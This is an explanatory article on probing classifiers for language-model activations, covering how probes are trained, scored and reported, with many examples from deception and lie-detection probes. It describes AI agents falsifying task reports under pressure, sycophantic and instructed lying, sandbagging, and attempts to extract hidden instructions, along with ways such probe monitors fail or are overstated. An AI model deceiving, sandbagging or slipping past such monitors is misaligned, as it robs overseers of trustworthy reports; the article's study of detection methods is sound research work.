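# What the accuracy of a probe classifier shows about a model's internal representations, and how to report it

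## What a probe is and how a probing experiment runs

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, the tense of a sentence, or whether an answer is false. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network, then test it on examples it has not seen. Since about 2015 they have applied the method to word vectors, image classifiers, translation systems and large language models.

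*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks are opaque even to their designers, who specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Behavioural testing shows which outputs a model gives for the inputs somebody thought to try. It doesn't show whether a model that gives a false answer has information about the true one somewhere inside. Probing is one way researchers try to find that information.

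### Layers, token positions and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the step from one layer to the next is a sum:

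h (after layer *l*) = h (after layer *l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector at a given position is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. The network's activations are the vectors it computes for a given input at a given layer and token position. A probe usually takes one of these vectors, h, as input.

A model with 32 layers and *d* = 4,096 produces 640 vectors to choose from for a sentence of 20 tokens, and the 4,096 numbers in each vector are unlabeled. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so a probe weighs all 4,096 numbers together.

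The token position matters too. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The dog that barks chased me", a probe on the vector at "barks" can only guess from context that the main verb will be "chased". Researchers sometimes add text to create a convenient position to probe. For one of its deception probes, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prefilled answer "No" after the model's response, and the probe reads the activations at the final token.

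### One experiment, step by step

Suppose the property is tense. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built a dataset for this in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label the main verb as present or past. They made 100,000 training sentences, 10,000 validation sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with half of each set in each tense. No form of a main verb occurs in more than one set, so a probe that has memorised "walked" as past gains nothing from it at test time. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the parser had labelled the tense correctly in 85% of them.

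The experimenter then runs the inputs through the network. Conneau and colleagues probed encoders that produce a single vector for a whole sentence. A language model produces a vector at each layer and token position, so the experimenter has to choose in advance which to use, such as layer 15 and the last token. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which should measure a temperature without changing it.

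The experimenter stores each activation h on disk with its label. Storage is optional, but it saves a lot of time because fitting a probe takes many passes over the training set. For one image network, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 examples a second by running the network and about 6,000 a second by reading stored activations.

Then the experimenter fits the probe. A linear probe computes

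p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row of weights for each class and b holds one constant for each class. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. With two classes the formula reduces to a single weighted sum, w·h + b, which a logistic function σ squashes into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting problem is convex: there are no local minima for the training procedure to get stuck in. Differences between the scores of two layers should then come from the activations and not from bad luck in training.

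Finally, the experimenter scores the fitted probe on the test set. The training score isn't a substitute, because a linear probe with more weights than training examples (say, 4,096 weights and 4,000 examples) can usually separate the examples perfectly whatever their labels are. The experimenter uses the validation set to make decisions during the experiment, such as when to stop training. The whole procedure can be repeated at every layer and the scores plotted against depth.

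### A linear probe in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example shows what a linear probe does. Suppose each sentence gives an activation h = (h₁, h₂), and training has produced the weights w = (1, 2) and the constant b = −3. The score is then h₁ + 2h₂ − 3. A sentence at (2, 1.5) gets a score of 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88 for "past". A sentence at (1, 0.5) gets a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the probe predicts "present". The points with a score of exactly 0 form a straight line, with "past" on one side and "present" on the other. The vector w is perpendicular to that line. Moving a point parallel to the line doesn't change its score, and moving it along w changes the score fastest, which is why people speak of a probe's "direction". The same is true in 4,096 dimensions, except that the line becomes a flat surface.

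Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, proved something similar for more than two classes. A classifier that picks the class with the highest linear score gives each class exactly one region, and that region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. High accuracy from a linear probe therefore means that most examples of each class lie together in one such region.

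Activations can also encode a property in a form that no linear probe can extract. For example, if past-tense sentences have activations at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and present-tense sentences have activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1), no straight line separates the two classes. If two points are on the same side of a line, so is their midpoint. Both pairs have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), so a separating line would need that point to be on both sides.

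A multilayer probe can. It inserts one or more hidden layers of simple nonlinear units between the activations and the prediction, most often ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here two units are enough:

score = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 · ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

This gives 0 for both past-tense points and 1 for both present-tense points.

Alain and Bengio avoided multilayer probes because training them is not a convex problem and because they thought it was too early to use them. Multilayer probes can also be much larger. With *d* = 4,096, a linear probe for two classes has 4,097 parameters, while one with a single hidden layer of 256 units has over a million. Some of the larger probe's score may then reflect its own computation.

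### What the score depends on

People tend to describe the result as a fact about the network: "layer 15 encodes tense, with 90% accuracy". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, gives a notation that makes this harder to do. The original model is f, and f_l(x) is its activation at layer *l* for the input x. The dataset that trained the model is D_O. The probe is g, and it maps f_l(x) to the property z. The labelled dataset for training and testing the probe is D_P. The performance of the probe is then

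PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

The score depends on four things. In an earlier study, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) varied all four. They froze the encoders of machine translation systems and trained probes to predict parts of speech.

- **The probe, g.** Their main probe had one hidden layer. A linear probe gave lower scores, though with similar trends.
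- **The probing dataset, D_P.** For one Arabic-to-English encoder, accuracy was 80.31% on a corpus with gold-standard tags and 89.62% on a larger one that an automatic tagger had labelled.
- **The model, f.** Swapping that encoder for one that builds its words from characters raised the first figure from 80.31% to 93.66%. The layer made a difference as well: in encoders with two layers, part of speech was easier to read from layer 1 than from layer 2.
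- **The model's training data, D_O.** Here they kept the Arabic sentences the same and changed only the language of the translations. Probes on the Arabic side did best when the model had learned to translate into English, worse for German, and worst for Hebrew.

The last result is odd, since Hebrew grammar is much closer to Arabic than English grammar is. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the harder translation task left the model with poorer representations overall. To check, they trained a model to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its activations were still worse for predicting parts of speech. A network's performance on its own task therefore doesn't always show how well a probe can predict a given property from its activations.

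So a reader can conclude little from a score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, without knowing all four components and having something to compare it with.

### From word vectors to deception probes

The earliest studies that fit this description date from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors. These vectors are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Köhn wanted a finer test of word vectors than their usefulness inside a larger system. The study used linear classifiers on seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense.

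Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks a year later and introduced the word "probe" for it. Their labels were the classes the network had learned to predict, so they were studying how the network's answer develops from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the error of a linear probe fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.77 about halfway through and 0.31 at the last block. The training objective doesn't directly require this decline, because the loss applies only to the final output.

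Later layers give better probe scores even though, by a basic theorem of information theory, a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that a linear probe measures how conveniently the information is laid out, not how much of it there is. As an illustration, they print a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion at a glance only in the photograph.

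In one of their smaller experiments, passing images through the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not prove that the network has learned anything. In another, a very deep network had a shortcut around its first half, and probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, even though training had apparently succeeded.

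Language researchers took up the method at about the same time, but for properties the network had not been trained to output. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a sentence's length, words and word order can be recovered from its vector. The translation study and the tense dataset followed in 2017 and 2018. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) probed small networks that solve arithmetic expressions to find out which intermediate quantities the networks track.

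Much current work uses nearly the same method to look for falsehood and deception in large language models, where the stakes are higher. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes linear probes trained on activations from six layers of a frozen model, from 30% to 90% of its depth, with a logistic loss and false statements as the positive class. It also describes an MLP probe with 256 hidden units for the same layers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, call linear probes a promising way to monitor AI systems for deception, but they also point to failures in quite simple cases, including flagging honest answers as deceptive.

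### Can it be read, and does the model use it?

A reader might draw two different conclusions from a good score. The first is that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can recover it from these activations, under these conditions, better than a stated baseline. The second is that the model uses the property, meaning that changing this information in the activations would change the model's output in the way we would predict from the property.

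Early studies often did not distinguish between information being present in a representation and the model using it. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that high accuracy indicates that the information "is indeed computed by the network", which makes it easy to assume that the computation serves some purpose. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that the model used the information.

The procedure doesn't justify that step. A probe at layer 15 uses only what the first 15 layers produce. Replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones would turn the model's output to nonsense but leave the probe's score unchanged. Barez and colleagues mention a less drastic possibility, that a property is left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it.

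Some properties that a probe can read serve no purpose in the representation. Adi and colleagues found that a classifier could sort sentences into eight length bands with 45% to 65% accuracy using only the average of their word vectors, while always guessing the most common band gives about 20%. Word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel, so averaging more of them tends to produce a shorter vector. This makes sentence length readable from the average, though nothing in the averaging uses it. To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, an experimenter has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

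## How a probe is scored

A fitted probe gives each test example a number, such as a 0.88 probability that an answer is false. Researchers can combine these numbers into a single score in several ways, and the same probe can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Accuracy, recall and AUROC from one table

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 answers from a language model, 100 of them false and 900 true. The probe looks for false answers, so those are the positive examples. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the true ones:

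| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers (positive) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True answers (negative) | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, here (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%. A classifier that ignored the activations and labeled every answer true would score 90%. A report of a probe's accuracy should therefore include this majority-class baseline. The tense dataset of Conneau and colleagues was split evenly between two tenses, so the baseline was 50%, and 89% would have been a good result.

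Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags, 80 / 100 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, 90 / 900 = 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positives (80%) and negatives (90%), which is 85%. A probe that always gives the same answer gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the proportion of positives.

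All of these measures depend on the threshold. Suppose the probe flags only 50 false answers and 9 true ones at a threshold of 0.8. The false positive rate falls to 1% and recall to 50%. Accuracy rises to 94.1%, although the probe now misses half of the false answers. To compare probes fairly, experimenters often fix the false positive rate first, say at 1%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the recall at that threshold. They should choose the threshold using data outside the test set.

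AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. The two thresholds above sort the answers into three bands, which is enough for a rough calculation:

| Probe score | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 81 |
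| Below 0.5 | 20 | 810 |

There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a false answer with a true one. In 50 × 891 + 30 × 810 = 68,850 of these pairs, the false answer is in the higher band. In another 19,080, both answers are in the same band, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is (68,850 + 9,540) / 90,000 = 0.87. With only the two bands of the first table, the same calculation gives 0.85, which equals the balanced accuracy. In practice, people use the exact scores instead of bands, so there are few ties.

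### Good ranking and poor detection

A high AUROC doesn't mean that a probe catches most positives at a tolerable rate of false alarms. For example, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as corrupted files or orders from a supposed authority. A language model then checked the agents' reports against the log of what had happened. It labelled a report as falsification if the report made an explicit claim that the log contradicted.

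To test probes, Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations at layer 27. The activations therefore come from a model reading the transcript, not from the agent that wrote it. The probe scores every token of the agent's text, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole trajectory (the record of one attempt at a task).

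The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 trajectories with falsification and 295 without. It detected all 37 at a false positive rate of 5%, 56.8% of them at 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% of positives at a 2% false positive rate.

These numbers are compatible because very low false positive rates contribute little to AUROC. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate across all thresholds, and false positive rates below 2% take up only 2% of the plot's width. A probe that detected no positives until the false positive rate reached 2%, and all of them from then on, would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

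In the AgentDecept figures, the false positive rate is per neutral turn, while recall is per trajectory. A trajectory has many turns and any one of them can get it flagged, so the probe might flag more than 2% of honest trajectories. If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, it puts an upper limit on that share. At the 2% threshold the probe misses 16 of the 37 positives, and every flagged negative scores higher than all 16. Since only 2.1% of negatives score higher than a given positive on average, at most 0.021 × 37 / 16, or about 5%, of the negative trajectories can be flagged.

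AUROC is a reasonable metric for testing whether a property is decodable at all. Recall at a low false positive rate is more informative for a monitor that runs on a large number of answers, most of them honest. At its stricter threshold, the example probe has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 is false, then among 100,000 answers the probe would flag 50 of the 100 false ones and 999 true ones.

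### How uncertain a score is

The 56.8% in AgentDecept is 21 of 37 trajectories, a sample so small that chance can shift the score a lot. If test examples are drawn independently, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p on n examples as √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. An accuracy of 85% on 100 examples has a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval from 78% to 92%.

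This formula fails near 0% and 100%. For the 37 out of 37 it gives a standard error of zero, as if no falsification could ever escape the probe. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors of, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

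For the AgentDecept probe, this gives 9% to 34% at a false positive rate of 1%, 41% to 71% at 2%, and 91% to 100% at 5%. AUROC needs another method, because each example is part of many pairs. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a few thousand new test sets from the original, each the same size and sampled with replacement, and recalculates the AUROC for each. The reported range contains the middle 95% of the results.

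When two probes are scored on the same examples, it takes less data to tell them apart than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Suppose they get 85% and 80% on 500 examples. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the probes tend to fail on the same examples, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.7 points. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the probes' scores on each example.

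With small datasets, experimenters often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every fold has been the test set. Every example is used for both training and testing, but the accuracy estimate is still limited by the size of the dataset. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on large independent test sets. For 100 examples, the binomial distribution alone implies errors of about ±7 percentage points, and the errors in brain-imaging data were around ±10. The spread between folds understates this error because the training sets mostly overlap.

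The spread over random seeds is also easy to misread, since it depends on what the seed changes. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed networks trained on recordings of brain activity. On some of their datasets, each seed drew a new split of the subjects into training and test sets, so the spread included differences between splits. On others the split was fixed, and a logistic-regression probe on a frozen network then gives the same result for every seed. They reported those scores without an error bar, which avoided the false impression of perfect precision that a zero-width bar would have given.

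### Examples that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent examples, and probing datasets often violate this. An experimenter might write 20 templates, such as "The capital of X is Y", and fill each one 50 times. If the probe handles one sentence from a template correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the 1,000 sentences are worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones. With m examples per template and a correlation ρ between results from the same template, the effective number is

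n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2 the 1,000 sentences are worth about 93. If results within a template always agreed, they would be worth 20.

Miller calculated the effect for language-model benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for shared passages. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, this threefold increase is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. The bootstrap should likewise draw whole templates, not single sentences.

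### Groups that end up on both sides of the split

When a random split puts examples from the same group in both the training and test sets, the interval is too narrow and the score itself is also wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, call this a form of leakage, which they define as a spurious link between inputs and target caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their examples is a study that set out to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images from the same patients in both its training and test sets. The published version of the survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields.

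In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how the data split affects a probe that predicts whether a language model has answered a question about scientists correctly. Their dataset has several questions about each person. For a Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.904 when they split the questions at random. When they kept all questions about a person together in either the training or the test set, it was 0.765 according to their table and 0.730 according to their text. On a larger version of the dataset, it fell from about 0.81 to about 0.63. The probe can do well on the random split by recognizing people about whom the model is often wrong, but this doesn't help it with new people. Tong and colleagues note that the comparison is imperfect because they used five-fold cross-validation for the split by person and single test sets for the random one.

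Leakage can also push a score down. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. In one prompt of each pair, the text contradicted what the model had learned, and in the other it didn't. A random split often put one prompt in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then tended to give the test prompt the label of the training prompt, and its accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, far below chance. When Yen put both prompts of each pair in the same set, it was 56%.

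The solution in both cases is to split by group, so that all examples from one template, person or pair go on the same side of the split. Conneau and colleagues did this with verb forms. Which groups to keep together depends on the claim. To claim that a probe works on new people, a researcher has to test it on new people, but a random split may be fine if the probe will only be used on the same people. Any step fitted to data, such as rescaling the activations to a common range, should also use only the training set.

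### Choosing a layer

Probing experiments usually cover many layers, and reporting only the best result can overstate how accurate the probe is. Suppose a model has 40 layers, none of which has any information about the label, and each probe is tested on 100 examples with balanced classes. Each accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If the 40 results are independent, the highest will be on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 61%. With 1,000 test examples, it would be about 53%.

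The layers of a real model are not independent, because each adds something to the vector from the layer before. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar activations, and their probes make similar mistakes. This reduces the inflation, and if all 40 probes gave identical predictions there would be none. But experimenters also try several token positions, prompts and types of probe, which increases the number of attempts.

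Varoquaux shows how much picking the best of many analysis variants can inflate a score. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and inverted the labels in every other session, so that no method should beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best variant reached 57% with 6 sessions and 71% with 4.

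One can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on a validation set and scoring only that layer on the test set. Jeon and colleagues measured what this changes. If M(s) is the score at stage s of the network, they pick the stage ŝ with the highest validation score, report M(ŝ) on the test set, and calculate

penalty = (highest test score of any stage) − (test score of ŝ)

The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and dataset, with a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of the 36, picking by test score also changed whether an inner stage appeared to beat the network's output. Inflation doesn't explain all of the penalty, since a small validation set can also pick a stage that really is worse.

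When there is too little data for a separate validation set, nested cross-validation can be used to choose the layer without using the test data. It runs a second round of cross-validation within each outer training portion and picks the layer from those results. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method to predict whether a model's program will pass its tests. It chooses the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights together, and reports a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 splits. In simulations with pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that scores from nested cross-validation or a separate test set did not deviate from chance at any sample size. Only methods that pooled training and test data inflated the scores.

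Even when the layer is chosen fairly, the score describes only that layer, and other layers can score very differently. On one test in Yen's study, the probes had an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20, which had been chosen by validation accuracy, 0.53 at layer 22, and 0.98 at layer 28. Two of the lie detectors in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model, chosen by validation, and were weak or near chance on most of the evaluations.

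It helps to show the score at every layer and mark the chosen one. A flat curve is reassuring because the choice of layer can't explain the result. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, one AUROC stays between 0.885 and 0.934 across all layers after the embedding layer in four models. If one layer scores high while its neighbors score near 0.5, the result needs more data before anyone relies on it.

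### Permutation tests

A permutation test asks how often a score this high would occur if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The experimenter shuffles the labels, trains and scores the probe again by the same procedure, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. The test also corrects for layer selection if the experimenter records the best layer's score in each shuffle, because the shuffled scores then come from the same search and reflect the similarity between neighbouring layers. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of layers, is simpler but stricter than necessary when the layers are similar. In grouped data, if all examples from a template share a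 label, the experimenter should shuffle labels between whole templates, not individual examples.

A small p-value rules out only chance as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the activations, including any link that exists only because another property correlates with the label. If the false answers in a dataset are all longer than the true ones, a probe that uses only length will also get p = 0.0005.

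*The Model's Tell* (2026) uses probes to detect attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When retrained on shuffled labels, the probes had an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.52, and the paper concludes that the original probes capture features of the intent to leak. The result is good evidence that the scoring procedure isn't leaking labels, but it doesn't show that the probes detect intent rather than other differences between the attacks and the harmless prompts, such as their wording.

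Yen had a language model split biographies containing a wrong year into separate claims. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. A probe trained on other data separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.98 and p = 0.0005, the smallest p-value the test could give. The result looked much less impressive after Yen scored the same claims with random directions in place of the trained probe. At layer 28, 95% of the random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

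A random direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on 170 claims would easily pass a permutation test, even though it was not trained on restored years. After correcting for the number of layers, Yen found that the trained probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, and even that result depended on how the random directions were drawn.

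## Why accuracy is reported for each condition

A confidence interval allows for chance in which examples of a given kind end up in the test set, but it doesn't cover other kinds of example. A probe may detect false answers to short factual questions and miss them in long conversations. If the test set contains both, a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so it is better to score the probe separately in each condition. A condition is one defined setting, such as a dataset, a prompt wording, a class of example, a layer, a model or a control.

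### One probe in four conditions

In an invented example, a researcher trains a linear probe to detect instructed lying, in which a prompt tells a language model to give a false answer and the model does so. The researcher then keeps the probe's weights and threshold unchanged and tests it on new questions in the training templates, new wordings of the instruction, long role-play, and honest texts that mention lying, such as a summary of a fraud trial.

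| Condition | Lies / honest | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates | 300 / 300 | 582 | 97% | 95% to 98% |
| New wordings | 100 / 100 | 164 | 82% | 76% to 87% |
| Long role-play | 50 / 50 | 56 | 56% | 46% to 65% |
| Honest texts that mention lying | 0 / 100 | 38 | 38% | 29% to 48% |
| All examples together | 450 / 550 | 840 | 84% | 82% to 86% |

The pooled accuracy of 84% is close to the accuracy for new wordings but far from the accuracy in the other three conditions. In role-play, the probe may be no better than chance, since the interval includes 50%.

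Pooled accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the separate conditions. If condition c has n_c of the N examples and accuracy a_c, then

pooled accuracy = Σ (n_c / N) · a_c

The pooled accuracy is 0.6 × 97% + 0.2 × 82% + 0.1 × 56% + 0.1 × 38% = 84%. The training templates have a weight of 0.6, perhaps only because templates are easy to fill in. If the test set instead had 100 examples from the training templates, 200 new wordings, 600 role-plays and 100 honest texts, the same probe, with the same accuracy in each condition, would have a pooled accuracy of 63.5%. Pooled accuracy depends on the mix of examples as well as on the probe, and the researcher could get any figure from 38% to 97% by changing that mix.

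The interval of 82% to 86% only estimates how much the score would vary across other samples with the same mix, and 63.5% is far outside it.

Averaging the four accuracies with equal weight gives 68%. This stops the largest condition from dominating, but the average then depends on how the researcher divides the data into conditions. If the table split the questions from the training templates into geography and history, each with 97% accuracy, the average of the five rows would be 74%.

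The bottom condition also differs from the others because it contains only honest texts. Its accuracy is therefore a true negative rate, the share of honest texts that the probe leaves unflagged. The probe wrongly flags the other 62%. A rule that called every text honest would score 100% here and 50% in each of the other conditions. AUROC isn't defined on this condition by itself, because there are no lies to compare the honest texts with.

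Even with two classes, accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake the probe makes. Its 56 correct classifications in role-play could be 14 of the 50 lies and 42 of the 50 honest answers, in which case it misses most lies but raises few false alarms. They could also be 42 of the lies and 14 of the honest answers, in which case it flags 78 of the 100 answers as lies. The table should give results for each class or at least recall and the false positive rate.

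### Pooled AUROC behaves differently

AUROC is the share of pairs of one lie and one honest answer in which the probe scores the lie higher. Pooling two conditions adds pairs in which the lie comes from one condition and the honest answer from the other. Suppose conditions A and B have the same size and class balance, and a probe orders all pairs correctly within each condition but scores every example in A higher than any example in B. A quarter of the pooled pairs match a lie from B with an honest answer from A, and the probe gets all of these wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, although it is 1.0 in each condition.

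Pooling can also make a probe look good when it cannot detect lies. Suppose 90 of the 100 examples in A are lies and 10 of the 100 in B are. A probe that scores every example in A above every example in B, but does no better than chance within each condition, has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Such a probe might have learned only to tell role-plays from factual questions, in a dataset where more of the role-plays contain lies.

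In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report scores for deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, both for each dataset and for the datasets pooled. They trained the probes on true facts that the model appears to state under a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that describes the model as either honest or deceptive. A logistic-regression probe that averages its scores over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.974 on the AI Liar dataset, 0.706 on the Roleplaying dataset, and 0.722 on the two together.

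AI Liar has 54 examples and Roleplaying has 742, both evenly split between honest and deceptive. Of the 158,404 pooled pairs, 729 (less than 0.5%) come from within AI Liar, about 87% come from within Roleplaying, and the remaining 13% mix the two. The near-perfect result on AI Liar therefore makes almost no difference to the pooled score.

The mix of conditions in the pooled data can also determine which probe scores highest. Bajwa and Poesio tried a simpler probe whose direction is the difference between the average deceptive activation and the average honest one. It scored higher than logistic regression on AI Liar (0.992 to 0.974) but lower on Roleplaying (0.654 to 0.706). Logistic regression scores higher on the pooled data because most of the pairs are from Roleplaying.

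These two datasets are worth reporting separately because their honest and deceptive versions differ in different ways. In Roleplaying, the scenario is the same and the answers differ. In AI Liar, the answer is the same, and only the system prompt makes it true or false. The training data resemble AI Liar in this respect, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this explains the gap.

### Choosing the conditions in advance

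A researcher who chooses conditions after seeing the scores can merge a bad result into a larger category or exclude it as an unsuitable test. Listing the conditions beforehand prevents this. Which conditions belong on the list depends on the claim the probe is meant to support. Claiming that a probe detects lying requires many conditions, whereas one is enough to claim that it detects instructed lying on a specific set of templates.

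One way to choose the conditions is to ask how the examples in use will differ from the training examples. They may differ in wording, topic, length or style, or the model may have written the answers itself, whereas the training data supplied them. It helps to change one of these at a time. In the invented example, long role-play changes both the length and the setting, so adding a short role-play condition would make the 56% easier to interpret.

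The list should also include honest examples that the probe could easily misclassify as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues describe a prompt that has the model play a Boeing spokesperson and asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but their baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. A test set whose honest examples are all ordinary factual answers would not reveal these errors.

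Other useful conditions separate two properties that usually occur together. For example, a false statement normally also violates what the user expects from the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", under which a true statement violates that expectation instead. They also collected cases of sycophantic lying, in which Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on any of five types of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the dishonest-prompt and sycophancy datasets. Without those two conditions, the probes would have looked far more general than they are.

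Sometimes a dataset already includes the condition that matters, but nobody has scored it separately. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy. Their positive examples are replies that agree with a user's false claim, and 29% of the negatives are replies that agree with a true one. A probe that only detects agreement would misclassify that 29%, so those replies are the most informative part of the data. Bajwa and Poesio list the lack of a separate score for them as a limitation.

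Their published figures allow a partial check. Every negative is compared with the same positives, so here the overall AUROC really is a weighted average over the two kinds of negative:

overall AUROC = 0.71 × (AUROC against corrections) + 0.29 × (AUROC against genuine agreements)

The AUROC against corrections can't exceed 1. The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples of the training type, so if the test set has the same proportions, its AUROC against genuine agreements must be at least (0.976 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 0.92. The probe therefore can't be detecting only agreement. On arithmetic questions, the same probe scored 0.879, which gives a lower limit of only 0.58, so there it may be detecting little more than agreement.

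Researchers can fix their predictions in advance as well as their conditions. Kumar (2026) did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* before collecting data from four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Kumar predicted that if deception corresponds to one direction in the activations, a probe trained on any one deception dataset should have an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all the others. The plan also included a dataset on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, but Kumar dropped it and explained that the models rarely followed the instruction to sandbag. A table should keep a row for a dropped condition, since readers will otherwise assume that nobody thought of it.

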